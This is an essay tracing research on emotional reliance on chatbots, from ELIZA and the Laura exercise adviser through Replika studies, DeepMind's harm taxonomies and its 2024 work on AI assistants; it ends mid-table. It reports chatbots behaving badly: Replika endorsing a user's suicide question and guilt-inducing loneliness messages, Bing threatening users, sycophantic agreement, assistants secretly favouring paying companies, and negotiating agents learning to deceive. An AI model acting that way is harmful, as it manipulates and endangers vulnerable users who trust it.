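# How AI Companies Began to Study Emotional Reliance on Chatbots, and What They Took from Earlier Ethics Research

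## Emotional reliance on chatbots before the AI companies studied it

Many people talk to chatbots about their feelings. Some use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which their makers present mainly as tools for work and study. Others use apps such as Replika, whose maker sells it as a friend. Some of these people come to need the conversations in a way that may harm their wellbeing or relationships. This is called emotional reliance, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published research on it since 2024.

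Concern about emotional reliance on chatbots predates the AI companies' efforts to measure it. Computer scientists had noticed people confiding in software in the 1960s. Ethics researchers included the risk in their lists of harms from 2021, and in 2022 a team at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee described in detail how users of one app were harmed. The companies could have taken the idea from this research, but it is harder to say whether they did or learned of the risk from their own products, and the dates alone are not enough to tell.

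### Five terms that are easy to confuse

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, defines affective use as use motivated by emotional or psychological needs rather than by a wish for information or help with a task. An example is a woman who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister to calm down. If, a year later, she can't settle after any bad day without the chatbot and has stopped ringing her friends, she shows emotional reliance.

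Overreliance means trusting or using a system more than its abilities justify. In early documents on AI risk, the word usually referred to cases like a student copying a date from a chatbot into an essay without checking it. But Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* uses "over-reliance" to include using a chatbot to meet all one's social needs, which is much closer to the woman's problem than to the student's.

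Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human feelings, motives or character to a thing, as when a driver thinks his satnav is annoyed with him. A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company builds and sells for friendship, romance or roleplay. One example is Replika, where users chat with a character they have named and dressed.

Any of these can occur without the others. The student may feel nothing for the chatbot. The woman may find it soothing and still think its advice about her sister is poor. The driver won't miss his satnav when he sells the car. Someone can also know that a chatbot is software and still need it badly, so a reliant user may learn nothing new from a reminder that "this is an AI".

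### From ELIZA to an exercise adviser called Laura

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* calls the first chatbot. The program did not understand what users typed. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, explains that it searched each sentence for key words. A key word triggered a rule that took the sentence apart, and another rule assembled the pieces into a reply. The program's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, turning a remark about being unhappy into a question about being unhappy.

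People confided in ELIZA anyway. The chatbot developer Richard Wallace writes, in an account reproduced on a Seton Hill University page, that when Weizenbaum told his secretary he could read the logs of all the conversations, she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. The story is second-hand and concerns one person, but it shows that someone may tell even a simple program things they want kept private.

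Thirty years later, the Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gathered experiments on the same tendency in *The Media Equation* (1996). Their line of research found that people respond socially to computers that give the right social cues, usually without being aware of it. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) reports that people liked a computer more when it flattered them, matched their personality or used humour. If the response is mostly unconscious, it isn't confined to naive or lonely people. But the experiments were short laboratory sessions, and nobody knew whether the effect would last once the novelty wore off.

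Bickmore and Picard tested that. They built an animated exercise adviser, Laura, who spoke in a synthesised voice while users picked their replies from menus. They randomly assigned 101 participants to three groups for a month. The first group had no Laura, and the second talked to her daily, but only about exercise. For the third, the researchers added small talk, sympathy, jokes and scripted references to earlier conversations.

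After four weeks, people with the sociable Laura liked her more than people with the businesslike Laura did (5.21 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale) and were more eager to keep working with her. At the last session, users could choose a plain goodbye or a sentimental one that told Laura they would miss her. In the sociable group 69% chose the sentimental goodbye, compared with 35% in the businesslike group. The two groups' exercise habits did not differ. Three people, all from the sociable group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

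Three people out of about thirty is not many. Bickmore and Picard wanted users to become attached, because research on psychotherapy links a good bond between therapist and patient to better results, and they were hardly looking for harm. They did see that the bond could serve other purposes, and mentioned sales software that would cultivate customers as human salespeople do.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, was more worried. Her book *Alone Together* (2011) drew on years of watching children with Tamagotchis and Furbies, toys that have to be fed and looked after, and older people with robot pets. She observed that people grew attached to machines that seemed to ask for care, an observation that later mattered a good deal for Replika. She feared that people would settle for these attachments instead of the harder work of dealing with one another.

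OpenAI's researchers knew at least some of this work by 2025, since Phang and colleagues cite Reeves and Nass as well as Bickmore and Picard. The citations don't show that the older research prompted the newer work.

### Users who felt that Replika needed them

After her best friend died in a car accident in 2015, Eugenia Kuyda started coding a chatbot to replace him, according to MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). Her company, Luka, launched the app as Replika in 2017, and by 2022 it had more than 10 million users. In its app-store description, Luka told them that Replika "genuinely cares about you".

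Early studies of the Replika app were mostly encouraging. Ta and colleagues (2020) and Skjuve and colleagues (2021) found users who felt supported and less alone, although some of Skjuve's participants feared the grief they would feel if they lost access. Both teams gathered their data in spring 2019, before Luka made the app more immersive and introduced its paid "Pro" tier. In a pilot study, Xie and Pentina (2022) applied attachment theory, a psychological account of how people bond with those they depend on. They warned that users might become dependent but did not show how this would lead to harm.

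In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) set out to fill that gap. They searched r/Replika, a public Reddit forum, for posts containing words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" or "suicidal". After discarding irrelevant posts, they had 582 from 500 usernames, dating from June 2017 to April 2021. They used grounded theory, in which researchers label what people describe, compare the labels across cases and build categories from them, rather than test a hypothesis. They ended with more than 70 labels. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts contained both.

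The core category was emotional dependence, a strong attachment that people kept up despite the distress it caused them. The term comes from the psychology of couples, and the OpenAI–MIT trial later used it for a questionnaire score. Laestadius and colleagues traced the dependence to several conditions acting together. Lonely or unwell people turned to Replika and found that it helped, and some had nobody else. Replika's messages also gave the character a life story and troubles of its own, and described it as lonely when the user stayed away. Feeling needed made users feel valued, and they came back more often.

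Replika users worried about the chatbot's feelings, which people who can't stop scrolling through social media don't normally do with an app. One user wrote of feeling guilty for neglecting the chatbot and imagined her waiting by her phone. Another asked whether it was ethical to delete something that could feel love and loneliness. Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, in which the user takes the partner's point of view and weighs its supposed needs against their own. They regard it as what separates this attachment from earlier models of technology dependence. Users could take the chatbot's point of view without believing it was real, as one showed by explaining both that it was not real and that the two of them really loved each other.

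Replika harmed these users in several ways. It sometimes answered badly when they were in crisis. When one user asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, it said yes. Some of its messages were so demanding that users compared the character to an abusive partner. Other messages described the character harming itself, and users tried to comfort it. The company, Luka, also did damage in late 2020 when it moved many free features into the paid Pro subscription. Users who could not pay wrote of losing a friend or a lover, and a few mentioned self-harm.

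A casual user could have ignored all this, and some found the absurd replies funny, but the same bad reply does more harm to someone who has no one else to turn to.

The 582 forum posts are good evidence that the pattern exists and of how users experience it, but poor evidence of how common it is. The researchers had selected posts about mental health from a forum of enthusiasts, so the ratio of 218 to 144 can't be generalized to Replika's millions of other users. Most posts also described a single moment, so they don't show how anyone moved from first use to dependence. The lonely posters generally said that they had been lonely before they found Replika. Laestadius and colleagues take that seriously, and argue against judging the harm without asking what other support these people had.

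*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the main report of the OpenAI–MIT trial, cites the role-taking finding to explain why dependence on a chatbot might differ from dependence on games or the internet. Monti (2026) goes further and treats role-taking as a moral wrong, arguing that Replika risks dehumanising people by demanding emotional attention when it can give nothing in return.

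### The students who said that Replika helped

The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from Replika users, in nearly the same period. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021, all of whom had used the app for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% counted as lonely, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also reported medium or high support from others.

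Maples and colleagues set out two competing predictions, that chatbots might displace human relationships and leave users lonelier, or that they might stimulate those relationships by giving people practice or confidence. In a group that made up most of the sample, 23% described stimulation, 8% described displacement, and 69% reported neither. About 63% described at least one benefit, most often having someone to talk to who was always there and didn't judge. Thirty students, 3% of the sample, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

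The thirty students' reports deserve weight, because they were unprompted and some were emphatic. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to these students without the app. It also excluded anyone who had given up within a month, perhaps after a bad experience, and Maples and colleagues caution that selection bias may have made the results look better. The number is often quoted imprecisely. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review from June 2026, gives it as 3% of "Replika users", although the sample was limited to students who had kept using the app. The review suggests that chatbots help mainly indirectly, by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions, and that they help much less in a crisis.

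The two Replika studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Each drew its sample in a way that favoured its findings, one from posts about mental health and the other from users who had stayed. Their findings about what users valued are also similar. In the Reddit posts, few people credited the app's dedicated mental-health tools, and the comfort came from the companionship. Among the students, the thirty who credited Replika with saving their lives were more inclined than the rest to see it as humanlike. If seeming humanlike is what made the app helpful, it also made people feel guilty for leaving. A designer can presumably remove the threats and the pleading without much loss, but Laestadius and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the humanlike quality as a whole and keep the benefit.

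### Why general assistants seemed a different case

Replika's users had downloaded an app meant to be a friend, while ChatGPT's users, from late 2022, had signed up for a tool that wrote emails and explained calculus. Phang and colleagues describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general-purpose tools, and Fang and colleagues treat general assistants and companion chatbots as two types that invite different kinds of conversation.

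There were decent reasons to expect people to become less attached to an assistant than to a companion chatbot. An assistant had no life story and sent no messages about how lonely it had been, and the Wisconsin team attributed much of users' attachment to those features. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had earlier followed users of Mitsuku, a chatbot that was built for conversation but was predictable and had no shared history with them, and found that no friendships formed. Fang and colleagues also cite an estimate that users of companion chatbots stay about four times as long as users of ChatGPT. The obvious danger with an assistant was that people would believe a wrong answer.

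This reasoning was weak because it relied on what the product was for. Laura was an exercise adviser, yet a little small talk was enough to make three people beg for her to stay. The technology did not clearly separate the products either, since Luka had used OpenAI's GPT-3 in developing Replika's own model. In 2022 a Google engineer voiced concern that the company's chatbot LaMDA might be sentient, and Laestadius and colleagues cited the episode that year as a sign that even specialists could come to believe a chatbot had needs.

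Users paid little attention to whether a chatbot was meant to be a companion or an assistant. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who used Replika or ChatGPT, found that some used Replika as a writing assistant and others confided in ChatGPT.

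## What the harm taxonomies of 2021–2023 said about humanlike systems

In autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers at the London AI company DeepMind began listing the ways language models might hurt people. A language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six groups, one of which was about conversation. That group is the obvious place to look for an early warning about emotional reliance. In it, they carefully explained why people trust humanlike software too much, but wrote very little about people who come to need it.

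### How a harm taxonomy works

Each entry in a harm taxonomy names a harm, proposes a cause, gives any available evidence and states whether the harm has been observed. In the 2021 entry on stereotypes, the harm is unfair treatment of a social group, and the proposed cause is that a model reproduces the associations in its training text, including harmful ones. As evidence, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. They label the risk "observed", meaning a well-documented problem that needs a remedy. Given the proposed cause, one possible remedy is to choose the training text more carefully, although they warn that it isn't always best to fix a risk where it arises.

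The other label, "anticipated", covers risks whose likelihood nobody had yet established. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version for an academic conference, made the distinction sharper. It defined observed risks as those that had already appeared in language models, and anticipated risks as those that hadn't but that experience with other language technologies made likely enough to deserve attention.

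Researchers from several disciplines identified some of the risks in workshops at DeepMind, where they tried to imagine what might go wrong. The team then searched academic papers, policy documents and news reports for risks they had missed.

### From humanlike conversation to misplaced trust

The 2021 report lists three risks under "human-computer interaction harms". The only one it labels "observed" is that voice assistants with female names and a submissive manner reinforce stereotypes about women. It labels the other two "anticipated": overreliance caused by anthropomorphism, and the exploitation of users' trust.

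The argument about overreliance is that a program that converses well encourages users to think of it as humanlike, because conversation is something people do with people. Users may then overestimate the program by crediting it with other human traits, such as empathy, sound reasoning or a consistent character, and rely on it for things it can't safely do. In the report's invented example, a user feels anxious and sad and wonders about finding a therapist or a friend. The chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy.

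Weidinger and colleagues cite Kim and Sundar (2012), who found that people responded more socially to a more humanlike chatbot, and were more inclined to believe what it told them, even though they knew it was software. Reeves and Nass had described the same automatic reaction to computers in the 1990s.

People who trust a chatbot may also tell it thoughts and feelings they would keep from an acquaintance, partly because they don't expect software to judge them. In one experiment the report cites, participants disclosed more private information to a humanlike chatbot than to a machinelike one. A company could use such disclosures for surveillance or to build addictive applications. A chatbot might also steer the conversation towards private matters. In the report's example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot responds by asking about their mood.

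The evidence for that kind of steering is thin. It comes mainly from an experiment in which two software agents negotiated and learned to deceive without being designed to. The experiment suggests that training a model to reach a goal can produce deception. It involved no lonely or anxious people, so it doesn't show how they would respond.

Feelings come up repeatedly in these pages, but nearly always in connection with some other harm. The anxious user's distress matters because it leads to bad therapy, and the cook's mood matters because it is private. The report comes closer to emotional reliance in two places. The first is a sentence about psychological harms "such as disappointment" when someone tries a chatbot in a role that doesn't suit it. The second is a comparison with recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a site like YouTube. Earlier research had linked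 video recommendations to excessive use, and the report suggests that people who follow a chatbot's recommendations might likewise spend their time badly and have lower wellbeing. That resembles the problematic use that the OpenAI–MIT trial later measured, but the suggested cause is the recommendations rather than a bond with the chatbot.

The section does not describe anyone growing attached to a chatbot, missing it, or seeing less of their friends because of it. It mentions "companionship agents" once, as one of the products that language models might make possible, although Replika had by then been available for four years.

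The conference version discusses these risks even more briefly. It drops the sentence about disappointment and the comparison with video recommendations, and keeps only a passing reference to addictive applications. Weidinger and colleagues (2022) made these cuts because they discussed observed risks in detail, with evidence and remedies, and only outlined anticipated ones. They also left out applications such as psychotherapy chatbots, making an exception only for general conversational agents. As a result, unstudied risks got shorter descriptions, even though the paper was meant to encourage foresight.

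The 2022 paper proposes that developers penalise or filter output in which a chatbot refers to a "self". In Replika, such a filter might have caught the character's life story and its complaints of loneliness, which were among the things that made users feel responsible for it.

The label "anticipated" was defensible given the research published at the time. Replika users had been describing guilt and dependence on Reddit well before the DeepMind team finished, but the Wisconsin team didn't publish its analysis of those posts until 2022. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) also acknowledged that there was little research on how people interact with powerful conversational agents, partly because few researchers in the field had access to them.

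### Other warnings from the same years

Some months before DeepMind's researchers, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had raised concerns about fluent text in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked whether language models were getting too big. They called a language model a stochastic parrot because it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, since people who know a language automatically look for an intention behind its sentences. They warned that people act on text that nobody meant. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

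The same habit could help explain why someone feels understood by a chatbot, but Bender and colleagues had other concerns. Their recommendations include documenting a model's training text and weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before building it.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, instead drew its taxonomy from a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has studied. The review covers computing research on harms from all kinds of algorithms, not just chatbots. One of its categories is interpersonal harm, which includes damage to people's wellbeing. The review found the most agreement and the deepest work on representational harms, such as stereotyping a group, and allocative harms, such as denying its members loans or jobs. Shelby and colleagues thought the literature probably understated the range of other harms.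 A taxonomy built from published papers has the same gaps as those papers, and emotional dependence on chatbots was one of the gaps in computing research.

In *Mirages* (2023), Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues looked more closely at which features of language make a chatbot seem human, such as a hesitant voice, the pronoun "I", or a claim to have opinions or to feel for the user. The harms they identified were mostly familiar, including overreliance on a system's output and the reinforcement of gender stereotypes. Their analysis was more useful to a designer than a general warning about anthropomorphism, because a designer can remove a claim to have feelings without changing the rest of the chatbot. Removing features one at a time could also show which of them users' comfort depends on.

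OpenAI addressed overreliance in March 2023 in the system card for GPT-4, a document reporting the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The card describes overreliance as excessive trust in and dependence on the model, which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and poor oversight. GPT-4 still made things up, but more convincingly than earlier models, because it wrote with authority and surrounded its errors with accurate detail. Users might therefore stop checking its answers, and in time they might lose skills or never acquire them. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models improved and more people used them.

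In this section of the GPT-4 System Card, "dependence" means relying on the model to be right, and the proposed safeguards also address mistaken beliefs about the model. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to express uncertainty and asked developers to explain its limits to users. The card adds that people may stop noticing the cautious phrases, or trust the model more because it sounds careful.

### Believing a chatbot and needing one

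A student who believes a chatbot too readily and copies a wrong date into an essay shows informational overreliance. Emotional overreliance is a need for the conversation itself, as when a woman can't settle after a bad day without ChatGPT.

If the date had been right, the student would have come to little harm. But a more perceptive chatbot might make things worse for the woman by giving her more reason to come back. The two problems also need different tests. Researchers can plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many people notice in an afternoon. To learn whether someone is becoming emotionally reliant, they have to follow that person for weeks and ask about friends as well as the chatbot.

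The two kinds of reliance overlap somewhat. A student who lets a chatbot do his research may lose the ability to do it himself, and a woman who always takes her quarrels with her sister to ChatGPT may get worse at settling them, in both cases through lack of practice. But the causes differ. In the DeepMind account, users go wrong by overestimating what a chatbot can do for them. Many of the Replika users in the Wisconsin study were troubled by what they thought they owed the chatbot, and correcting an inflated view of its abilities wouldn't have relieved their guilt.

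The harm taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines overreliance as causing people to become "emotionally or materially dependent on the model". Its only example is a loss of skills such as critical thinking, which the paper marks as hypothetical.

The neighbouring entry on persuasion and manipulation cites a real case, a 2023 press report about a personalised AI assistant that persuaded someone to harm themselves. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same report to illustrate how a system can become a person's trusted partner and use that closeness to push them into unsafe behaviour. The paper therefore treated a case that centred on a bond as evidence of manipulation, while its entry on dependence had no real case. This could easily mislead a tester working from the manipulation entry, who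 would check whether a chatbot urges people to do dangerous things. A chatbot that never does so would pass, even if some of its users could no longer manage without it.

| Work | Harm named | Supposed cause | Evidence offered | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues (2021) | People act on text that nobody meant | Readers find intention in fluent text | Linguistic theory and reported incidents | Not mentioned |
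| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Overreliance, unsafe use, manipulation | Humanlike conversation inflates trust | Experiments with earlier chatbots | Not mentioned; brief remarks on disappointment and excessive use |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | The same harms | The same cause | Similar experiments, in less detail | Not mentioned; a reference to addictive applications |
| *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) | Many, including harm to wellbeing | The design of algorithms and the social setting | A review of computing research | Not a category of its own |
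| GPT-4 system card (2023) | Unnoticed mistakes, loss of skills | Convincing errors and growing familiarity | OpenAI's observations of GPT-4 | Not mentioned under overreliance |
| *Mirages* (2023) | Overreliance on output, stereotypes | Humanlike features of language | Earlier research on dialogue systems | Not among the main harms |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | Overreliance | None given | One hypothetical example, about skills | Named in the definition |

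### Few tests included any people

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) wrote mainly about testing. They argued that nobody can judge a system's safety by examining the system alone, because the harm depends on who uses it and for what. They proposed three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation examines the model and its parts, such as its outputs or training data. Human interaction evaluation studies people as they use the system. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on a whole society, economy or environment.

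The paper illustrates the layers with misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe them depends on the setting and on whether the product labels its content clearly, so finding out requires a study of users. The effect on public trust in the media may appear only when the system is very widely used. For emotional reliance, a capability test might count how often a chatbot tells users who are leaving that it will be lonely. Learning whether such messages make anyone stay would require a study of users, and learning whether people were seeing less of one another would require population data.

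Weidinger and colleagues also recognised that some effects take time to appear, citing Turkle's suggestion that the isolation caused by overusing technology may show up only after frequent use, and between sessions rather than during them. If she is right, conversation logs could look healthy even when the user is becoming isolated.

For the human layer, the paper recommended behavioural experiments, research with users of particular products, and passive monitoring of how people use a system. Each method has a weakness. A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause but may not resemble ordinary life, and a small one can miss a harm that affects few people. Monitoring covers real use on a large scale but leaves out what people think and feel, so the paper suggested adding interviews and surveys. The framework's three layers still appear in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper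 on disagreement among the people who label data for AI.

The team gathered every evaluation its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They kept those that had been applied to a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images, sound or video, and sorted them by type of harm, medium and layer. Even the 83 evaluations of representation harms covered only a small part of the subject, with 17% of them devoted to bias about gender and occupation. Evaluations were especially scarce for information and safety harms, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and harms to human autonomy and integrity, a category that included overreliance.

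Most existing tests also examined the model alone, without people using it. Emotional dependence was therefore neglected on two counts, because few researchers tested for that group of harms and they seldom ran the tests with users that it required. The paper attributes this partly to company habits, since developers announcing a new model mostly published capability tests, which they could run cheaply and repeat often.

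The team counted only methods that had already been applied to generative AI, so Bickmore and Picard's month-long experiment with Laura would not have qualified. Psychologists already had questionnaires for loneliness, and researchers had given one to Replika users. The shortage probably arose less because researchers didn't know how to measure such things than because nobody had tried to do so with the new general assistants.

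### Guesswork without a ranking

Much of this was arguably guesswork. The 2021 report gives no probabilities for its anticipated risks, and much of its evidence about conversation comes from customer-service bots and other older systems. It also doesn't rank its 21 risks by severity, so a funder who could pay for only one study could not have used the list to choose between chatbots posing as therapists and fake research papers. Such lists also tend to grow, because adding a harm takes little effort.

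Weidinger and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their taxonomy is a starting point and a snapshot, and that a full ethical judgement would have to weigh the benefits of language models, which they leave out. They defend listing unproven harms on the grounds that research models were quickly turning into products and outsiders had little access to them beforehand. If developers waited for independent evidence of harm, they argue, it would arrive after the product did. The 2023 paper makes the same point with Collingridge's dilemma, named after the writer on technology David Collingridge. The dilemma is that a technology is easier to change early on, before people know what it will do.

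This is a good answer to the charge of speculation. ChatGPT came out less than a year after the 2021 report, so a study of emotional reliance begun the day the report was published might barely have finished before then.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about ranking. A reader with limited time will rank the risks even if the taxonomy doesn't, and "observed" looks more urgent than "anticipated". The DeepMind team's own conference paper devoted more space to the observed risks. The team could reasonably say that ranking risks of unknown likelihood would have been false precision, and they did call for further analysis of the anticipated ones. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that choosing which harm to measure is a value judgement, and they want affected groups to have a say in it. Researchers could also use the paper's count of tests to choose, starting with harms that nobody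 can yet measure, though a harm can lack tests because it is trivial. The 2023 paper does not settle whether emotional dependence was a trivial harm or a serious one, and some of the same researchers took up the question the following year in Google DeepMind's work on AI assistants.

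## Google DeepMind's work on relationships with AI assistants

In April 2024, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 20-chapter paper. Its 57 authors included Laura Weidinger, Maribeth Rauh and Renee Shelby, who had all worked on the harm taxonomies of the previous three years. The 2021 taxonomy had not mentioned people growing attached to a chatbot. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) gave the subject its own chapter and tried to explain what makes a relationship with an assistant go wrong.

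They define an assistant as a system that people talk to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out tasks for them, such as booking a holiday. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues developed the chapter into a conference paper, *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), which argues that a user could form a relationship with any conversational assistant, including one meant for teaching or office work. If that is right, the makers of general chatbots have to deal with the problem too, not just companies like Luka.

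### Why people might grow attached to an assistant

People grow attached to an assistant partly because it seems human. It calls itself "I", expresses preferences and may speak aloud. Gabriel and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that this impression is largely involuntary, because people make sense of unfamiliar things by comparing them with what they know best, other people. A wish for company strengthens this tendency, so the people who most need company may also be the most likely to find it in a machine. Gabriel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people whom the researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanlike robot as more human.

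Designers choose some of an assistant's humanlike features, such as a name or a voice. Others come from the training text, because people wrote most of it and often wrote about themselves. According to an analysis that Gabriel and colleagues cite, a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain remarks that would be anthropomorphic coming from an AI, such as a claim to have cried at a film. A company may therefore have to remove humanlike behaviour that it did not choose to add.

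Attachment also takes time. Unlike a search engine, an assistant can talk with the same person for months and remember what they told it. Bickmore and Picard had to script Laura's references to earlier conversations by hand, but a modern assistant with memory can produce them for every user.

An assistant is also harder to give up because it can act on the user's behalf and help with almost anything. Suppose the woman who takes her quarrels to ChatGPT also lets it run her calendar and write her job applications. If she stopped using it, she would lose that practical help as well as a source of comfort.

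The range of tasks an assistant handles also makes its role unclear. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts telling it about personal troubles. A tutor and a counsellor should behave differently, and the company may not know which one the user thinks they are talking to. This uncertainty about roles explains emotional reliance on general chatbots better than their humanlike features do, because people can come to treat a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one.

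### Four values from human relationships

The DeepMind researchers took their standards from relationships between people. They deliberately set a low bar, counting a relationship as appropriate unless it was inappropriate. People disagree about what the ideal relationship with an assistant is, or whether to have one at all, and the researchers wanted users to decide for themselves. They settled on four values.

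- **Benefit.** A relationship should generally do the people in it some good. If its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a case against it.
- **Human flourishing.** A relationship should leave people room to grow into who they want to be. The idea comes from virtue ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with good character.
- **Autonomy.** People should act on motives of their own. Medical ethics puts this into practice through consent, which is valid only if the person is able to decide, has the relevant information and isn't under someone else's control.
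- **Care.** People should commit themselves to meeting one another's needs. Where one side holds more power, as a nurse does over a patient, that side has to be attentive and responsible.

A person can benefit from each conversation with a chatbot and still not flourish over time. The woman may feel better every evening after talking to ChatGPT, but a year later have fewer friends and less patience with her sister. Someone who assessed each conversation separately would find nothing wrong.

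It is also hard to say whether her life is going well. Gabriel and colleagues describe three philosophical theories in their chapter on wellbeing. Hedonism defines wellbeing as the balance of pleasure over pain, so the chats are good for her if they leave her happier overall. In desire theories, her wellbeing depends on whether she gets what she wants, but supporters disagree about whether that means what she actually chooses or what she would choose if she were well informed and had time to think. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them, so her lost friendships may count against the chatbot even if she doesn't miss them.

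A developer who wants an assistant to support wellbeing has to pick one of these theories or combine several, and Gabriel and colleagues ask developers to be open about their choice. The developer then has to measure wellbeing. The easiest things to measure, such as clicks and ratings, may have little to do with how someone's life is going. Most existing measures of wellbeing also rest on correlations. If an assistant's heaviest users are lonely, the assistant may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that observation may not be enough and that researchers may need to run experiments.

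### Four risks, and a case for each

Manzini and colleagues pair each value with a way of violating it.

An assistant violates the value of benefit when it directly causes emotional or physical harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users. Later that year, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a drink that would give off chlorine gas. Manzini and colleagues admit that such cases are anecdotes and that users had often provoked the systems to some extent. The drink would also have been dangerous to someone with no feelings about the meal planner, but a relationship can add to the risk because people may follow bad advice when it seems to come from a friend. In the paper's most serious case, a man took his own life in early 2023, apparently after long conversations about his fears for the environment with a chatbot based on GPT-J, a model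 from the research group EleutherAI. His death is a good reason to study the risk, but it can't show how much the relationship contributed, because nobody knows what he would have done without the chatbot.

An assistant harms a person's flourishing when it limits their chances to grow, and Manzini and colleagues worry that relationships without friction do this. One Replika user told a reporter that people come with "baggage, attitude, ego", whereas with the chatbot she was in control. An assistant may agree with everything because its developer wants to keep people using it, or because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If ChatGPT always takes a woman's side against her sister, she may never consider that she started the quarrel, and she may come to expect the same agreement from everyone else.

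This is the most speculative of the four risks. The Replika user's remark explains why someone might want a chatbot that never argues, but it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed her. Few of the students in the Maples survey said that Replika had displaced their human relationships, though a sample of people who had kept using the app can't rule out the risk.

The risk to autonomy is the one closest to emotional reliance. Manzini and colleagues say that attachment ranges from harmless forms, like a child's love of a toy, to forms in which a person finds it very hard or impossible to part with the technology. They loosely call the latter "emotional dependence", citing the Wisconsin study of Replika for the term. They argue that a free decision requires information and an acceptable alternative. Someone who can't bear to lose an assistant has no acceptable alternative to keeping it, so whoever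 controls the assistant has power over them. A company could use that power to extract personal data, for instance. The user has no such power over the assistant, because they can't hurt its feelings or make it ashamed.

Replika's messages about being lonely without the user fit this account well, since they worked by making it painful to leave. The account applies less clearly to the woman and ChatGPT. Even if nobody exploits her need and the chatbot never asks her for anything, she is less free to leave than she was. But much of the harm is that she no longer calls her friends, which is a matter of flourishing, and a developer who guarded only against exploitation would overlook it.

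Trust makes exploitation easier. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it acts in the user's interest, which they call alignment trust. The 2021 taxonomy was mostly about competence. Alignment trust can grow out of affection, even in people who know they are talking to software. In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who picks holidays to suit her. She may be right that it is good at booking flights, but it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

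The fourth risk is that people come to depend on an assistant in practical ways while its developer makes no matching commitment to them, which violates care. Manzini and colleagues describe a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, they are left without either the assistant or the programme. Something similar happened in early 2023, when Luka removed certain features from Replika and some users felt that they had lost a best friend or that their partner had "got a lobotomy".

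Doctors and therapists have a duty of care to the people who depend on them. Manzini and colleagues think the moral reasons behind that duty plausibly apply to AI developers too, though they don't claim that the same rules do. At a minimum, a developer that ends a service should take steps to limit the harm to its users.

The paper also recommends that developers avoid designing assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them say they missed the user, and that researchers look for ways to test for such dependence. Therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance, could serve as a model. Asking for consent once isn't enough, because someone who accepts the terms of service on the first day can't know what the assistant will mean to them a year later.

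### From attachment to a map of harms

In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) developed another chapter of the April paper, on anthropomorphism. They list 19 humanlike features with an example of each. The features range from using the word "I" to having a body that moves like a person's, and include remembering facts about the user, claiming to be the user's best friend and claiming to feel lonely when the user is away. They stress that these features aren't necessarily harmful, and that the harm comes later, through trust or emotional attachment.

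| Harm | How it could arise | Status |
|---|---|---|
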